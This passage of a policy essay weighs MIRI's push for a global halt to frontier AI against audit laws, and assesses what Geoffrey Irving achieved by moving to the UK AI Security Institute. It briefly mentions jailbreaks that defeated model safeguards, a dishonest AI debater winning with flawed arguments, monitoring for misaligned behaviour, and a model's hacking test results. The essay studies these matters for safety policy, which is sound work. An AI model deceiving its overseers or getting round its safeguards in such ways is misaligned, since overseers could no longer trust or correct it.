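Green-Lowe was open with Congress about catastrophic risk, but he would not ask it for a pause. He thought a global moratorium would probably work better than compulsory audits if anyone could enact and enforce it. But in his experience, congressional staff responded to the idea with "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", while they invited him back when he talked about audits.

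MIRI, by contrast, says in its communications strategy that it wants the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that nothing less will prevent misaligned systems from destroying humanity. If that is true, an audit law could do harm by persuading legislators that they have dealt with the problem. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the research agenda of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, considers several ways the world might handle AI, from light regulation to countries sabotaging one another's projects. It finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all of them except the one in which governments build an off switch and then halt development.

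Critics of public campaigning say it makes researchers lose the trust of the people they need to persuade. One reader told MIRI that it would probably fail to gain political influence and would put people off technical research. Another supported the change of strategy but found Yudkowsky's TIME article unprofessional. In it, Yudkowsky said that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and someone on MIRI's communications staff later called the wording a mistake. The dissenter at MIRI wanted technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, for government advisers and company leaders instead of philosophical arguments for the public.

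Campaigners reply that quiet advice leaves politicians unaware of the danger. Green-Lowe's experience partly supports them. He met many congressional staff who had never heard that AI might be catastrophic. He also found that two long congressional reports on AI used the words "existential" and "alignment" only in footnotes that dismissed the risk. Experts had been advising Congress throughout that period, but little of what they said about extinction appeared in the reports.

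The best evidence that public campaigning can work comes from MIRI itself. In December 2025 it said that its conversations with policymakers were noticeably more productive than a year earlier, and that several members of Congress had told it the book had influenced their thinking. It admitted that this might not lead to action. Green-Lowe was describing meetings before the book came out, so both accounts could be accurate, though both organisations were asking for donations when they gave their accounts. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* is also favourable. It describes a gathering of PauseAI, which campaigns for a treaty against superintelligence. Its author found the group more reasonable than expected and came away more supportive, but this is the view of someone the group won over, and it doesn't show how legislators respond.

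The two camps want some of the same measures. The Center for AI Policy's bill would have required wholesalers to report large sales of AI chips, and data centres to identify their customers, partly so that the government could quickly order a pause if it chose to. MIRI's off switch needs the same information. The camps disagree more about what should happen next. Under an audit law, a company that passed the audit could build superintelligence, while MIRI would forbid any company even to try until the science had changed drastically.

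Stuart Russell, the Berkeley alignment researcher, has tried to present a prohibition on superintelligence as closer to ordinary regulation. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, he says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Most industries already accept that principle. But if MIRI is right that nobody is close to knowing how to make superintelligence safe, the demand would amount to a ban for a long time.

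By late 2026, several AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees had called for a slowdown, or at least for the option of one. MIRI welcomed this in its post *Meeting the moment*, though an industry slowdown would fall well short of the halt it wants. It has also compiled a memo of statements supporting global AI governance from Chinese officials and other prominent figures, which should help it answer politicians who say Beijing would never agree.

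## Did the moves achieve more than staying in research would have?

A researcher who moves into government leaves research undone, and somebody else might have done the government job nearly as well. A list of achievements in office therefore can't settle whether the move was worthwhile. Its net value is what the mover achieved beyond the next-best hire, minus the research lost beyond what a replacement did:

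net value = (G − H) − (R − S)

G is what the mover achieved in the new post, and H is what the next-best candidate would have achieved there. R is the research the mover would have done by staying, and S is the research their replacement did in the old job.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher who moves into government achieves 10 units of impact there, and the next-best candidate for the job would have achieved 7. Suppose also that the researcher would have achieved 8 by staying in research, and their replacement there achieves 6. The move is worth (10 − 7) − (8 − 6) = 1. If the next-best candidate for the government job could have achieved 9, the move would be worth −1, even though the researcher did the same work in government.

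The formula simplifies a lot, leaving out any good work the next-best candidate may have done in the job they kept because the mover took this one. Its four terms also need a common unit, and nobody knows how many alignment papers are worth one well-drafted international agreement. The formula still shows what someone would have to find out before calling a move a success.

### Irving's move, term by term

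Geoffrey Irving's move from Google DeepMind to the British institute is the best case for examining this question, because he has said the most about what he did.

| Term | On record | Still a guess |
|---|---|---|
| G: his work in government | The institute's tests, papers and grants, and his own account of his advice | How much of it was his doing, and what his private advice changed |
| H: the next-best hire | The institute struggled to recruit senior researchers | Who else would have taken the job, and how soon |
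| R: his research had he stayed | His work at DeepMind up to 2023 | What he would have discovered after that |
| S: his replacement's research | DeepMind continued to do safety research | Whether anyone there took up his particular questions |

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Irving said the institute finds it much easier to hire talented junior people than senior ones. Without him, it might have appointed someone far less experienced or left the post empty for months, so G − H could be large. But experienced researchers are scarce outside government too. Resolution, the nonprofit he later co-founded, says donors can't spend their money faster partly because too few people could help found new organisations. So scarcity favours a move only if the shortage is worse in government than where the researcher worked before.

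Irving told 80,000 Hours that many safety researchers at AI companies should leave for government, because the companies already have so many that each one adds less. He said these researchers tend to see their own research agenda as unique, when "probably the lab would pick up the slack". He added that it would probably be bad if they all left at once.

This is plausible for someone whose colleagues do similar work, but less so for Irving. In the same interview, he complained that the companies do hardly any theoretical alignment research. If he is right, DeepMind may not have replaced the theoretical work he would have done.

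One unsolved problem shows how uncertain R is. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes tested Irving's debate method by having people argue about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw in it. Irving says there is still no good solution. If he had stayed at DeepMind, he might have spent two years on this problem and solved it, or made no progress, and we can't infer which from his work in government.

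### The wording of the Seoul commitments

At the second AI safety summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to define the severe risks their models might pose and to hold back products whose risks they couldn't reduce. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalls that colleagues asked him in his first few days at the institute to comment on the wording so that the technical details were right. He writes in his 2024 essay that he went to Seoul with the British delegation.

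The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) presents the commitments as an agreement by leading AI organisations and credits no adviser. The only evidence connecting Irving to the text is his own account. There is little reason to doubt it, since a new research director would get this kind of task, but he doesn't say which words he changed.

Small changes can matter in a document like this. For example, a promise to test models "before deployment" might not cover a model that a company uses only internally, and a specialist is more likely than a diplomat to notice the gap. But Irving started only weeks before the summit, when the drafting was presumably well advanced. The AI Security Institute already had more than 30 technical researchers, including two other research directors, and one of them could have checked the text. Unless Irving caught a mistake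 that they would have missed, G − H is probably small here.

The wording also matters more if companies keep their promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report that three of the four developers that agreed at Bletchley to pre-release testing had not yet given the institute access. The technology department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Yoshua Bengio told Tech Monitor (2024) that the commitments were an important step but would "obviously" need regulation alongside them.

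Government access to unreleased models improved. By the end of 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes had published results from joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It isn't clear whether the companies cooperated because of the commitments they had signed in Seoul or because the institutes had negotiated with them separately.

### The Mythos tests

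The best evidence that the institute's tests reached policymakers comes from April 2026. Soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, AISI published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the testers thought would take a person 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model.

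The testers couldn't say from this result whether the model could break into a well-defended system. They had given it access to the network and told it to attack. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

On 15 April, the technology secretary and the security minister warned business leaders in a letter that AI could increasingly do hacking work that used to require rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis 2026, *AI cyber threats*). They cited the institute's tests as evidence that Mythos was "substantially more capable", according to Digital Watch's *AI-driven cyber threats prompt UK warning to businesses*. A week later Ofcom, the communications regulator, cited the same tests in a letter to operators of essential services, but called the model "incrementally more capable" at exploiting weaknesses than any the institute had assessed before. The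 ministers and Ofcom disagreed about how big the advance was, but both used the tests to urge organisations to improve their defences.

This is good evidence that the institute mattered but weak evidence that Irving did. The published evaluation names no individual. The institute began tracking models' hacking abilities in 2023, before he arrived, and such tests depend at least as much on security specialists as on alignment researchers. Irving advised on how to draw out a model's full abilities, so he may have improved the tests. He says other governments also took up the Mythos results, but he doesn't name them.

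Ministers might also have written their letter without the institute, since Anthropic had already said the model was too dangerous for general release. But some people suspected the company of scaring the public as a tactic, and the institute's tests gave ministers better evidence than the company's description of its own product.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that the institute would sometimes present its own research to another government, along with findings from METR or Apollo Research, another nonprofit testing group. He said officials listened much more than if the nonprofits had come by themselves, because governments sometimes listen only to other governments. If so, this part of G comes largely from working for a state, and the next-best hire would have had the same advantage.

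Even a good tester needs access to the models. In June, US export controls on Anthropic's newest models applied to cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The US government lifted the controls less than three weeks later. The British institute evidently needs the goodwill of the US government as well as the companies.

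### Safety cases and the Alignment Project

Irving's own contribution is easier to see in the institute's research on safety cases. He helped start that work, whereas another director might have only expanded the testing.

It is harder to find a decision that this research changed. Irving says the institute has already strengthened the companies' protections. OpenAI and Anthropic introduced monitoring for misaligned behaviour after the institute began studying such methods, but both companies have their own safety researchers and might have introduced it anyway.

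The Alignment Project, the institute's fund for outside researchers, is much better documented. It started in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026, AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reported £27 million in total funding and the first 60 grants, or about £450,000 per project if the grants used all the money. The institute had received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, invited 101 full proposals and sent those to expert reviewers.

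Some of the money went to people who had not worked mainly on alignment. Economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

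If even a few of these projects would not have happened without the fund, it may have produced more alignment research than Irving could have done at DeepMind in the same period. How many would have happened anyway is a guess. The backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, and some of them would probably have spent money on alignment without the fund. The White House had also called for similar funding a week before the launch, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

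Irving also didn't run the fund alone. The institute's alignment team ran it, and its head, Benjamin Hilton, came from 80,000 Hours and the civil service, not from a research career at an AI company. (He is not the Jacob Hilton who worked at OpenAI.) Irving's influence shows more in the choice of subjects. The team admitted that many questions in its first research agenda were about debate and scalable oversight (using AI to help people supervise systems they couldn't check unaided). These were Irving's specialities, and the team said it wanted to cover other areas in as much detail later.

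The fund also shows how quickly such work can stall. In February the institute said it would open applications for a second round that summer. By August, it said in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Irving and several members of the alignment team had left by then. The institute gave no reason for the change, and the departures may have had nothing to do with it. If they did cause it, Irving's team was hard to replace, and the government lost part of the benefit of their work within months of their leaving.

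The evidence for a policy effect is therefore strongest for the Mythos tests, but Irving's part in them is the least clear. He contributed most clearly to safety cases and the Alignment Project, which are both research.

No published study appears to separate what the movers achieved from what their institutions achieved. The British institute reviews its own work each year, but readers can't tell from a list of achievements what would have happened without the institute or particular staff. Although R would remain a guess, an outside researcher could estimate G and H better by comparing drafts of the Seoul commitments from before and after Irving's comments, asking officials which test results changed a decision, and finding out who else was considered for his job.

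### What the moves cost

When a senior researcher leaves, the field loses a supervisor as well as the papers that person would have written. The technical field roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, so it could easily make up for a few dozen departures in headcount, but newcomers need experienced people to supervise them. Irving kept supervising after he joined the government, and he recommends the institute to junior researchers partly for its mentoring. His new nonprofit, Resolution, may be worse for them, because it doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. Its founders admit that by recruiting experienced researchers they may leave beginners with fewer opportunities.

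Another objection is that government testing gives companies credibility without restricting what they do. A company can say the state has tested its model, even though the British institute can't stop the release. Even an alarming result can be good publicity, because customers who heard that Mythos was better at hacking than any earlier model also learned that Anthropic had a very capable model.

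The reply is that the institute also publishes results that companies would not choose to advertise. In May 2024 it reported that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, could defeat the safeguards of the models it tested. Without the institute, companies would still release their models, and the public would have fewer independent results to judge them by. This is a good defence of the tests the institute publishes but a much weaker one of tests that stay private, since the company gets credit for cooperating and outsiders can't see how its model did.

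Many of the findings stay private. In its May 2024 progress report, the institute said it had tested a frontier model before release and would "share more in due course". Irving writes that a lot of its influence happens behind the scenes, "and I assure you it is happening". That may well be true, but nobody outside government can check, so it would be wrong either to dismiss this work or to count it at full value. Secrecy is useful, especially for tests that could teach people to attack computers, and Irving lists closeness to the security services as one of the main advantages of a government post. The risk for researchers is that officials decide what stays secret, as happened when the White House stopped publications by staff at the US institute.

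The last drawback is conflicts of interest, which are hard to avoid in such a small field. Transformer reported, for example, that Paul Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest well-known donor. People told Transformer that researchers generally handle such ties in good faith, but the ties still look bad and can make a shared opinion seem better tested than it is. Managing a conflict properly can also keep an expert out of important work, as when Christiano recused himself from model evaluations.

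The British institute also has a conflict of interest, because it tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies fund its Alignment Project. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the project's funding. The company wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and that it wanted to support ideas from outside the leading companies. Expert review makes it harder for a company to choose which projects win, but the institute still has a reason to stay on good terms with a donor. Without company money the fund would have been smaller, and the institute could not have hired Irving if it had barred people with company experience.

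### Irving's change of mind about independent research

When Irving left DeepMind, he thought he was giving up safety research for policy advice, a view he now calls a "bad take". In *Reflections on AISI*, he writes that his "AI lab blinders" kept him from seeing how much research people could do outside the companies. He argues that company researchers naturally concentrate on the work that only companies can do, and then come to believe this work matters most. He also blames company culture and "a dose of groupthink" for the narrow range of methods they try.

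The institute's research partly supports his view. David Africa, one of its researchers, led work showing that training a model to behave consistently can make its written reasoning harder to follow. Irving and his colleagues also published a paper arguing that automating alignment research will be harder than people expect. Developers notice and fix mistakes that leave a model weak, but they may not get a second chance if a mistake leaves a very capable model misaligned. Africa and Irving could have done this work at a company, but they didn't have to be at one to do it.

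The research that Irving did and supervised in government makes up for some of what he would have done at DeepMind, so he gave up less research by moving than he expected in 2023. But DeepMind was not his only alternative. R should stand for the best research he could have done anywhere, which might have been at an independent organisation like the one he runs now. His time in government looks less impressive if the alternative was founding Resolution in 2024, which would have given it two more years to work before superintelligence might arrive.

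Irving probably couldn't have founded Resolution then, at least not on this scale. It relies heavily on AI to run experiments, and its founders think this became practical only after coding agents improved rapidly from late 2025. They also say the institute's alignment team and Timaeus, the small research group that joined them, decided to combine partly because they had already worked well together. Irving's government job therefore helped make Resolution possible, even though the job now looks like a second-best choice by comparison.

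Some of this work continued in government after he left. MATS's *UK AISI Alignment Red Team* describes a group at the institute that still tests frontier companies' models for signs of misalignment before release.
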